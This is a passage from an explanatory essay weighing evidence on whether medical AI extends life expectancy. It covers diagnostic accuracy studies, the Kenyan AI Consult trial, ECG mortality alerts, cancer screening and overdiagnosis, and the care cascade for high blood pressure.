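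Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested AI on more typical patients. They chose 76 at random from a Boston emergency department and gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors the text of each patient's record as it stood at three points in the visit. Two other doctors scored the diagnoses without knowing who had written them. At triage, when staff know least, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients, while the doctors did so for 42 and 38. By the time patients went to a ward or intensive care, the records had more information, and o1 did so for 62 patients and the doctors for 60 and 53.

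Nobody acted on these opinions, and Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and what to do immediately, which doesn't always require the exact diagnosis. Both the AI and the doctors worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patient. In a separate test on 18 teaching cases, an earlier version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss, which matter most for survival.

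### Whether doctors help or hinder the AI

Giving doctors an accurate AI has improved their diagnoses surprisingly little. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 50 doctors to solve written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without. Brodeur and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 92% when it worked alone.

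In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue from results like these that once AI alone reliably beats doctors alone at a task, having a doctor check the AI's work makes the results worse. They expect that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some medical thinking tasks without supervision, and perhaps many.

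Emanuel and colleagues, whose evidence Medical Economics summarises, cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations. People, especially experts, tend to override a computer's advice even when they know it is more accurate, and people lose skills they stop using. In chess, too, computers working alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers by 2017.

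The article notes that most of the evidence comes from simulated patients, and that a few recent studies still found doctors as good as AI or better, for example at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat. It adds that AI can fail unpredictably when testers try to mislead it, and that robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies on their own. Two of its authors also have a financial interest, because Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied that physicians have to stay in the loop.

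The physician Sumant Ranji raises an objection that matters more for length of life in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that hospitals have spent decades improving the measurable steps of care and have learned that this doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. His example is a trial in Kenya.

### The Kenyan trial

The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

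As an officer typed notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked them and showed a green light for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. The officer could read the advice and choose whether to follow it. The AI cost four US cents per patient. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned 3 and 14 days later to ask what had happened. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

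When experienced Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the officers' diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes were about 70% higher with AI. This fits *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to the same network, in which clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

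The trial did not show that AI made patients healthier. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the raw result because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went into hospital, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure didn't change either.

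These patients had little room to benefit. Only 1.5% were over 55, most had a fever or an infection, and 98% recovered without a treatment failure even when the officer had no AI. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so AI might help more at a poorly run clinic. The two-week follow-up was also short. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy at one of the clinics who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted the officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had sent him home, the mistake might easily have gone unnoticed for more than two weeks.

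### Alerts for hospital patients at risk of dying

Deaths are much more common in hospitals, so trials there have a better chance of detecting a benefit. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. The program they tested uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. Doctors received the program's report for a randomly chosen half of the patients, along with a warning if the estimated risk was in about the top 10% for hospital patients.

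Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. This is a 17% reduction (with an uncertainty range of 1% to 30%), or about one death prevented for every 140 patients. The reduction was 31% among patients with high-risk tracings, where the alert group also received more intensive care. The cardiologist Eric Topol had just reviewed the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before this one, and he writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none had set out mainly to reduce deaths.

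By the Gompertz rule, cutting death rates by 17% at every age would add about two years to life expectancy. The alerts would add much less, because they reach only people already in hospital, and the trial followed patients for only 90 days.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Among high-risk patients, 2.4% of those without alerts died of heart disease, compared with 0.2% of those with alerts. If a tenth of patients were high-risk, that is roughly 19 deaths compared with 2. A warning that gives doctors no new treatment is unlikely to prevent 90% of such deaths, so luck probably accounts for part of the gap. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggested that the benefit may have come from the extra attention that alerts brought and not from the AI's prediction, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*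 (2023). A trial could test this by comparing the AI's alerts with alerts from a simple score based on pulse and blood pressure. Many of the researchers may also profit from the program, which a computer manufacturer has licensed.

No other hospital appears to have repeated the trial. The closest thing to a replication is a randomised trial of 13,631 inpatients at the same medical centre, which Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. It tested a different alert, which warned doctors that the heart might be pumping weakly. Doctors newly diagnosed a weak heart in 1.5% of patients with the alert and 1.1% of those without. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients with the alert and 4.5% of those without had died, and there was no difference after adjustment. The trial is weak evidence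 against Lin's result, since it followed patients for a shorter time and used an alert for a single condition. AI also increased diagnoses of weak hearts in a larger trial in American primary care, but *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither trial was designed to show a benefit to patients.

Two newer studies of hospital wards reported fewer deaths, but neither was randomised. At RWJBarnabas Health in the United States, an AI risk score automatically called a rapid response team, the staff who rush to patients who are getting worse. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality was 18% lower. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the lower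 mortality as an association, so other differences between the patients could explain some of it.

The other study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 35,627 admissions, 2,906 of which triggered an alert. Among patients with an alert, those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had about half as many cardiac arrests as the others and a 35% lower risk of dying in hospital. But a patient who died before anyone could respond would count among the others, which makes responding look useful even if it does nothing. A randomised trial of an AI early-warning system at four Korean hospitals should give a better answer. It finished recruiting in March 2026, and its researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward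 Patients*.

None of these hospital alerts came from a chatbot. For language models, Topol concluded in a 2026 review that there is "very little evidence for LLMs benefiting patients or doctors for health outcomes", apart from help with administrative work. According to Marcus, in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, a *Nature Medicine* editorial that partly inspired the review supports a similar conclusion. Topol is more positive about medical AI in general, and in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026) considers the reading of medical images its greatest contribution so far. Randomised trials, including some in cancer screening, support that view.

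The evidence is thin partly because few companies have had to produce it. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised 258 AI medical devices in 2025, mostly without requiring new trials. Among devices with clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from randomised trials, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

### Why accuracy has not yet become better health

Superhuman clinical AI would remove some of the obstacles between a better diagnosis and a longer life, but not all of them.

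Superhuman medical AI would be stronger than the models in these trials. The Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o, which did worse than o1 in the Boston emergency study. On five written cases about treatment decisions, Brodeur and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 42% and an early version of o1 scored 89%. But bad advice was probably not the main problem in Kenya. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree.

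Clinicians often didn't take the advice. They fully followed 195 of those 1,000 red alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. In the cardiac arrest study, staff responded within 24 hours to fewer than half of the alerts. Clinicians might trust a better AI more, although the experiments that Emanuel and colleagues cite suggest that many experts would still overrule it. An AI that was legally allowed to treat patients by itself would avoid this problem.

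Superhuman AI would only partly solve the problem of missing information. Reiter's *AI for Healthcare* cites a 2026 study in which language models did well when given a medical question directly or when talking to a simulated patient, but poorly with real people, who forget and misunderstand things. A better system would ask better questions, but it still couldn't learn about a symptom the patient never noticed.

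For many patients, a better diagnosis would make little difference. In the trial by Tsai and colleagues, the alerts led to about 28 extra diagnoses of a weak heart, while about 300 patients in each group died. If early treatment had saved a tenth of those 28, there would have been about three fewer deaths. In Boston, one of the doctors had nearly caught up with the AI by the time patients were admitted, so the AI's early lead would mainly help people with emergencies such as sepsis, where a few hours can decide whether a patient survives. Greater intelligence doesn't change this or supply missing treatments. The Kenyan baby needed a specialist and medication, and may need surgery.

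Even a real benefit could be too small for a trial to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deaths, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Autopsy studies suggest that diagnostic errors directly cause about 4% of deaths in hospital. If an AI prevented all of those deaths in a hospital where 4.3% of patients die, as in the Taiwanese trial, the death rate would fall to about 4.1%, and researchers would need about 400,000 patients to detect the change. Primary care has the same problem. The Kenyan trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, and one of its authors, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Superhuman AI would not make these trials much smaller, because better diagnosis can prevent only a limited number of deaths.

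By the same calculation, the 17% fall in deaths in the Taiwanese trial is about four times what an AI could achieve by preventing every death that diagnostic error directly causes. Either chance exaggerated the effect, or the alerts worked mostly by getting patients closer monitoring and faster treatment for illnesses doctors already knew about.

AI can also help with treatment directly. In a 2023 randomised trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose clinicians adjusted it in the usual way. These patients already had the correct diagnosis, as do many people whose high blood pressure or high cholesterol is inadequately treated.

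## Earlier detection and overdiagnosis

Better diagnosis could also help people who have no symptoms. Screening these people is the part of medicine where AI has the most evidence from randomised trials. Doctors find more cancers with AI's help, but that doesn't necessarily lengthen lives. An earlier diagnosis increases the time between diagnosis and death even if the patient dies on the same day they would have anyway. Screening also finds cancers that would never have harmed anyone.

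### When finding disease early helps

Tests can detect many diseases before the patient notices any symptoms. Surgery can often cure bowel cancer that hasn't spread, but once the cancer has reached other organs, drugs usually only delay death. Doctors can also prevent some cases by removing polyps, the small growths from which most bowel cancers develop.

The benefit of earlier detection depends on how much better treatment works before symptoms appear than after. Doctors can usually cure testicular cancer even after it has spread, so finding it earlier adds little. Early detection also adds little if the disease is already incurable by the time a test can detect it, or if the patient would have died of something else first.

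### Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis

Suppose a woman dies of cancer at 76. If her doctor finds the cancer at 74, when it starts to cause pain, she lives for two years after the diagnosis and does not count as a five-year survivor. If a scan finds it at 70, she lives for six years after the diagnosis and does count. Five-year survival among patients like her would rise from 0% to 100%, but she would still die at 76. She would only spend four more years as a cancer patient. Those four years are the lead time, the amount by which a test brings the diagnosis forward.

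Length bias arises because screening is better at finding slow-growing disease. Suppose 100 people have fast tumours, which a scan can detect for six months before symptoms appear, and 100 have slow tumours, which it can detect for four years. Yearly scans will find all the slow tumours but only about half of the fast ones. Two-thirds of the cancers found by scans are therefore slow, while all those found through symptoms are fast. Patients whose cancer was found by a scan will live longer on average than those whose cancer was found through symptoms, even if treatment does nothing.

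Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. An overdiagnosed cancer differs from a false alarm because a pathologist looking at the tissue would agree that it is cancer. Suppose 100 people in a town have a dangerous cancer and 20 of them survive for five years. A new test finds those 100 people and another 100 whose cancers would never have grown. Everyone in the second group survives, so five-year survival rises from 20% to 60%, but 80 people still die.

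Doctors can't tell which patients they have overdiagnosed. A woman whose surgeon removed a harmless tumour looks the same afterwards as a woman whose life the surgery saved. Researchers can still estimate how common overdiagnosis is by randomly offering screening to half of a large group. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the unscreened half will catch up as its tumours cause symptoms. Any extra cancers that remain in the screened half after many years were overdiagnosed. To find out whether screening saves lives, researchers compare deaths among everyone in each half, and none of the three biases can distort that comparison.

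### South Korea's thyroid cancers

In 1999 South Korea began a national screening programme for several cancers. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra for about $30 to $50. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, in more than 40,000 people a year, and it had become the country's most common cancer. Deaths from it stayed between 300 and 400 a year (Ahn, Kim and Welch, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014).

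Autopsies suggest that the extra cancers were tumours that would previously have gone undetected. At least a third of adults have tiny thyroid tumours that count as cancer under a microscope, and very few of these ever cause symptoms. Regions where more people had scans also had more diagnoses. Deaths could also have stayed unchanged if thyroid cancer had become more common while screening saved lives, but a true 15-fold rise within 18 years is very unlikely.

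Nearly all the patients had surgery, and about two-thirds lost the whole thyroid, after which most people need replacement hormones for life. About 11% developed a shortage of the hormone that controls calcium, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. At that rate, surgery would have paralysed the vocal cords of about 800 of the people diagnosed in 2011, twice the number the disease killed that year. After a group of doctors campaigned against the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within roughly a year.

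### How much life the established screening tests add

*Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests* (Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues, 2023) combined 18 randomised trials with 2.1 million participants and compared deaths from any cause between people assigned to screening and people who were not.

| Screening test | Years of follow-up | Change in deaths from any cause | Estimated days gained (95% range) |
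|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidoscopy (a camera in the lower bowel) | 15 | −2% | 110 (0 to 274) |
| CT scans for lung cancer, in current and former smokers | 10 | −3% | 107 (−286 to 430) |
| Colonoscopy (a camera in the whole bowel) | 10 | −1% | 37 (−146 to 146) |
| PSA blood test for prostate cancer | 10 | −1% | 37 (−37 to 73) |
| Mammography for breast cancer | 13 | 0% | 0 (−190 to 237) |
| Test for blood in the stool, every two years | 15 | 0% | 0 (−55 to 55) |

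Only sigmoidoscopy had a statistically significant effect, and its range extends down to zero. Bretthauer and colleagues suggest that the gains are so small because some people die of complications from tests, surgery or other treatment, and others avoid one cancer but soon die of something else, often because smoking or excess weight raises the risk of both.

Bretthauer and colleagues calculated the days in the table by multiplying the length of follow-up by the percentage fall in deaths, so 2% of 15 years became 110 days. But only about 15% of the participants in the sigmoidoscopy trials died during those 15 years, and preventing 2% of these deaths would have added only about a week per person by the end of the trials. Most of the benefit would come later. If death rates stayed 2% lower for life, a 65-year-old would gain about two months, according to the Gompertz rule with the earlier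 adjustment for age.

The main objection is that the trials were too small and too short to show an effect on deaths from all causes. Bretthauer and colleagues concede that no single cancer screening trial was big enough. In their sigmoidoscopy data, the screened group had 20% fewer deaths from bowel cancer than the comparison group (661 against 827). But about 20,000 of the roughly 137,000 people in each group died, so a reduction of 166 deaths lowers the total by only 0.8%. By the usual formula for trial size, reliably detecting that difference would take about 1.4 million people in each group.

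The same data also suggest that chance inflated the result for sigmoidoscopy. The screened group had 408 fewer deaths from all causes, but 242 of those were not from bowel cancer, and a bowel examination can't explain most of them. If sigmoidoscopy really cut deaths by 0.8%, the lifelong gain for a 65-year-old would be about three and a half weeks.

An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre criticised Bretthauer and colleagues for using mammography results for women over 50, whose death rate did not change, when the same source reported a 1% fall for women of all ages. The team's additional analysis with younger women gave a gain of 47 days, with a range from a loss of 142 days to a gain of 237. Another critic, quoted by Medical Brief, argued that "screening was never designed to increase longevity" but to prevent premature deaths from cancer. That is a reasonable defence of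 screening, since an early death from cancer is worth preventing even if the average gain is small, but it doesn't change the forecast of average lifespan.

The trials also underestimate what screening can do because some people refused the tests they were offered, some in the comparison groups got tested anyway, and the mammography trials date from the 1980s and 1990s. But computer models that assume every prevented cancer death lengthens life still give small average gains, with a few people gaining years and most gaining nothing. Bretthauer and colleagues cite estimates of 15 days for sigmoidoscopy, 32 for breast screening and 71 for lung screening.

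### AI in mammography and colonoscopy

The largest randomised trial of AI in screening is the Swedish trial MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports its main results. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the standard method, or with AI support. The AI program scored each image for risk, sent most of them to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas.

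The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years. These tend to be aggressive. The AI group had 82, which is 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group, but the range of uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI was not much worse than two radiologists. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% without causing more false alarms, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

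It is less clear whether AI saved lives. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, which implies about 338 and 262 detected cancers. AI helped radiologists find about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women developed an interval cancer. The other 65 or so would have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Later screening rounds could show which, because the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round if AI only found them early. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that a test detects, can't show this because overdiagnosed cancers also raise it.

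The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are in the direction that would save lives.

AI has also increased detection in colonoscopy, where it highlights possible polyps on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. Topol counts 40 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection of polyps and adenomas, the kind of polyp that can become cancer, by more than 20%. Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues combined 21 such trials in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and detection of large or advanced ones, which are much more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. With AI, doctors also removed about one extra polyp with no potential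 to become cancer for every six patients. No trial has yet shown that AI colonoscopy prevents deaths.

### A blood test for many cancers

Galleri, a blood test made by the company GRAIL, looks for signs of more than 50 kinds of cancer at once. Dying tumour cells release DNA into the blood, and the chemical tags on this DNA differ from those on DNA from healthy cells. An AI program reads the pattern and predicts whether the person has cancer and in which organ, as McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains. Most of these cancers, including those of the pancreas and ovary, have no established screening test.

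NHS-Galleri, the first randomised trial of such a test, enrolled about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England. Everyone gave blood up to three times, a year apart, and researchers tested the samples from half of them and stored the rest. *Effect of Screening with Multicancer Early-Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, September 2026) reported the main results. Stage III and IV cancers, the two most advanced stages, were 3% more common in the tested group, with a range from 8% fewer to 14% more. The researchers had hoped for 20% fewer, according to *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

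*First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the blood test was positive for only about a third of people with cancer. About half of the people with a positive result turned out to have cancer, and fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer had a false alarm.

The most encouraging figure is a 14% fall in stage IV cancers, those that have spread to distant organs, with a range from 26% fewer to no change. Lead time and overdiagnosis can add early cancers to the count without removing advanced ones. Some cancers that would have reached stage IV may have been found at stage III instead, a shift the main outcome would not show. The geneticist Richard Houlston, quoted by Pulse, called secondary findings of this kind "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit" when a trial misses its main goal. Finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV also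 doesn't guarantee a longer life, because the patient may still die on the same day as they would have with the later diagnosis.

Overdiagnosis remains possible. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that, counting all cancers, screening found 1,173 in the tested group and 290 in the untested group, a difference of 883. The tested group had 646 fewer cancers found in other ways, such as through symptoms, so it had 237 more in total. Those 237 are a mixture of cancers that will appear later in the untested group and cancers that would never have appeared. Up to about a quarter of the extra cancers found by screening may therefore be overdiagnosed, although chance makes this share uncertain.

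Experts disagree about what to do next. An editorial published with the results said unambiguously that the test is not ready for population-wide screening, Levin-Scherz notes. The same month, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration voted 10–0 that Galleri is safe, 6–4 that it is effective and 7–2 that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths, and McGill University estimates that a trial able to do so would take at least ten years. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026) announced another British trial of cancer blood tests, with tens of thousands of patients.

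Screening can also harm people who never take the test. A study in *JAMA* by Mann and colleagues compared English regions that took part in NHS-Galleri with regions that did not. According to epocrates, patients with suspected cancer waited somewhat longer for a diagnosis in the participating regions because the extra follow-up tests competed for the same scanners and specialists. Widespread AI screening would increase that competition unless hospitals also expanded.

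### Finding pancreatic cancer years early

Overdiagnosis is a smaller worry for pancreatic cancer, which kills most of the people who get it, usually because doctors find it after it has spread. The Mayo Clinic trained an AI model called REDMOD to look for faint changes in the pancreas before any tumour is visible. Its researchers tested it on nearly 2,000 abdominal CT scans that radiologists had originally read as normal, including scans of people who later developed pancreatic cancer. REDMOD flagged 73% of the scans from that group, a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists who reread the scans caught 39%, according to Particle.news' *Mayo Clinic AI Finds Preclinical Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT*.

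REDMOD's difficulty is false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 12% of people without cancer. Suppose one in 1,000 people who have an abdominal scan will develop pancreatic cancer within three years. Among 100,000 people, REDMOD would flag 73 of the 100 future patients and about 12,000 others, or more than 160 false alarms for each cancer it caught. Surgeons can't remove a tumour that nobody can see, so everyone flagged would need repeated scans to check whether one appeared. The Mayo researchers plan a trial called AI-PACED to measure how the model performs in practice. Until the results are in, nobody knows whether finding these cancers 475 days earlier would save patients or only mean that they knew about the cancer for longer.

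### Could AI tell harmless disease from dangerous disease?

Topol makes the broadest case for AI-led early detection. Cancer, heart disease and neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's take about two decades to develop before symptoms appear. Topol argues that during that time AI could combine everything known about a person, including medical records, blood tests, scans, genes and data from wearable sensors, to identify who is at risk and track whether treatment lowers that risk. AI can already estimate a person's risk of heart disease from a photograph of the retina, and identify women with normal-looking mammograms who are likely to develop breast cancer within five years. Delphi-2M, a model built with the health records of 400,000 people in Britain and nearly two million in Denmark, predicts which diseases a person will get over the next 20 years and when. Topol also proposes a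 global database in which AI could find a patient's "digital twins", people with very similar data whose later health is already on record.

On this view, a superhuman system could also solve overdiagnosis. Doctors now put tumours into a few broad categories, while AI can infer a tumour's mutations and the patient's outlook from a microscope slide. With enough data, it might recognise the thyroid cancers that will never grow and advise leaving them alone. This is plausible because dangerous and harmless tumours must differ physically, even if nobody yet knows how. Some of the difference may lie in the patient, such as how well the immune system holds the tumour back, but a system could measure that too.

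To learn to separate harmless tumours from dangerous ones, a system needs examples of both, with a record of what each did without treatment. Such examples are scarce because surgeons usually remove tumours soon after diagnosis. If a patient is well ten years later, the record can't show whether surgery cured a dangerous cancer or removed a harmless one.

Training on more of the same records would not help. Thyroid cancer was the most common cancer in South Korea's records for 2011, so a model trained on them would predict that people who attend check-ups have a high risk of it. The prediction would be accurate, because their doctors would diagnose it, but useless for deciding whom to treat. A system like Delphi-2M, which learns from diagnoses, has the same weakness wherever screening is common.

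Some existing data show how disease progresses when nobody intervenes. REDMOD's researchers could learn from old scans because radiologists had missed the early signs, so the patients went untreated. Hospitals hold millions of such scans. Researchers could also test the stored blood from the half of NHS-Galleri's participants who got no results, and find what share of those with a positive sample never developed symptoms of cancer. This would be one of the best available measures of overdiagnosis for the test, and it would not expose anyone to additional risk.

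The evidence is weaker for conditions that doctors already watch and treat. In Touch with Science's *AI could help gauge cancer risk after a scan* (2026) describes a model that sorts pancreatic cysts, most of which are harmless, by cancer risk. Its developers used records of 8,707 patients from ten US hospitals. The model flagged about 82% of scans that preceded a diagnosis of cancer or a high-grade precancerous change within a year, and about 9% of the others. That could spare many people unnecessary follow-up. But some patients with a high-grade change would never have developed cancer. Surgeons usually remove such cysts, so the records can't show which patients those were.

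The most direct way to learn how early disease progresses is to leave it untreated and follow the patients. In the British ProtecT trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men with early prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring. After 15 years, about 3% of the men had died of prostate cancer, with no significant difference between the groups. The cancer had spread in about 9% of the men assigned to monitoring and 5% of those assigned to surgery or radiotherapy. By then, about 60% of the monitored men had received surgery or radiotherapy, so the trial gives an incomplete picture of untreated disease.

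Such studies take decades because some tumours grow slowly, and superhuman intelligence can't make them grow faster. Amodei himself lists missing data and the speed of the physical world among the limits on intelligence, and both apply to overdiagnosis. Research AI might shorten the wait by discovering why some tumours stop growing, but researchers would still have to check its predictions against untreated patients.

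Most of the harm from finding the thyroid tumours came from operating on them, so AI could reduce it sooner and more simply by monitoring small tumours and recommending surgery only for those that grow. Since 1993, doctors at Kuma Hospital in Japan have offered patients with very small thyroid cancers regular scans instead of surgery. In a study of 1,235 patients, the tumour had grown noticeably in about 8% after ten years, and none of the patients died of it. AI could read enough scans to monitor millions of small tumours this way, but this would not work for cancers that spread before they are large enough to measure.

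### The most that earlier detection could add

With existing treatments, detecting cancer earlier would probably add less than a year to life expectancy. Clarke, Hubbell and colleagues, several of whom worked for GRAIL, estimated in 2020 that if every cancer now found at stage IV were found at stage III instead, deaths from cancer within five years of diagnosis would fall by 15%. If those cancers were spread evenly over stages I to III, deaths would fall by 24%. Curing all cancer would add about three years to life expectancy, so these reductions would add roughly five to nine months. This is optimistic, because it assumes that a cancer caught earlier is as curable as the cancers now found at that stage. Some of the cancers now found at earlier stages are less aggressive, and some patients would learn of their cancer sooner without living longer.

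A test like Galleri would add less. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, a modelling study from before the NHS results, predicted that three yearly tests would cut late-stage cancers by 6 to 23% and cancer deaths over five years by 6 to 9%. If that reduction in deaths lasted, it would add two to three months of life. The NHS trial found 3% more late-stage cancers with screening, which is worse than the model's most cautious prediction, although the result's range of uncertainty overlaps that prediction.

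Better treatments would raise these limits, since finding a cancer early adds more years of life if doctors can cure it. For heart disease and stroke, by contrast, doctors can already detect the main risks decades early with a blood pressure cuff and a cholesterol test, and they have cheap drugs that lower blood pressure and cholesterol.

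## Getting known treatments to people, and people to take them

About 1.4 billion people have high blood pressure, and fewer than a quarter of them have it under control, although the standard drugs are cheap. Health systems lose people at every step between having a condition and having it controlled, a sequence researchers call the care cascade. Superhuman clinical AI could fix the problems at the steps where people lack good medical advice. It would do less for people who stop taking their pills, can't afford them or live near a clinic that has none.

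### The care cascade for high blood pressure

High blood pressure, or hypertension, damages the arteries for years without symptoms and then causes heart attacks and strokes. Drugs protect people fully only if they know they have the condition, take the drugs, and take enough to bring the pressure down to its target. The share of people under control is therefore a product of three fractions:

controlled = (share aware) × (share of the aware who take drugs) × (share of the treated who reach the target)

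| | World, 2024 | United States, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Target (mmHg) | below 140/90 | below 130/80 |
| Aware of the condition | 57% | 59% |
| Of those aware, taking drugs | 80% | 86% |
| Of those taking drugs, at the target | 51% | 40% |
| Controlled, of everyone with hypertension | 23% | 21% |

The world figures come from WHO's *Global report on hypertension 2025* (2025) and cover ages 30 to 79. The American figures come from the National Center for Health Statistics' *Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2024). The columns aren't directly comparable. Under the stricter American target, nearly half of American adults have hypertension, and fewer of them count as controlled than would under a looser one. American awareness, treatment and control had not changed significantly since 2017–2020.

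Because the fractions multiply, perfecting one step helps only as much as the other steps allow. Of Americans with hypertension, 21% have it under control. With the other steps unchanged, that would rise to 35% if everyone with hypertension knew about it, to 24% if everyone who knew took drugs for it, or to 51% if everyone on drugs reached the target. Pickersgill, Msemburi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling global 80-80-80 blood pressure targets and cardiovascular outcomes*, note that this last step has the largest gap in most countries.

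Better advice could help at each step. An AI that read everyone's medical records could find undiagnosed patients with high readings, although it would miss people who never have their blood pressure measured. Among Americans with hypertension, only 27% of those under 40 know they have it, compared with 74% of those aged 60 and over. Prescribing is the easiest step to automate, because a short protocol covers most patients. At the last step, some patients miss the target because their doctor never raises the dose or adds a second drug, which AI could correct, while others miss it because they don't take the pills.

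Good organisation can greatly improve blood pressure control without new drugs. Kaiser Permanente's health system in northern California raised the share of its hypertensive patients with blood pressure below 140/90 from 44% in 2001 to 80% in 2009. It kept a list of every patient with hypertension, followed a simple protocol and prescribed two drugs in one pill. In a Los Angeles trial of 319 Black men, pharmacists met customers in their barbershops and adjusted their drugs there. After six months, 64% of them were below 130/80, compared with 12% of men whose barbers had only encouraged them to see a doctor. An AI could make the pharmacists' decisions, but it might not replace a barber the men had known for years.

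A British trial with 622 patients tested something closer to automated care. An online programme prompted patients to measure their own blood pressure and prompted their doctors to change the drugs when it stayed high. After a year, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was 3.4 mmHg lower in these patients than in those who received ordinary care.

### How many deaths complete control would prevent

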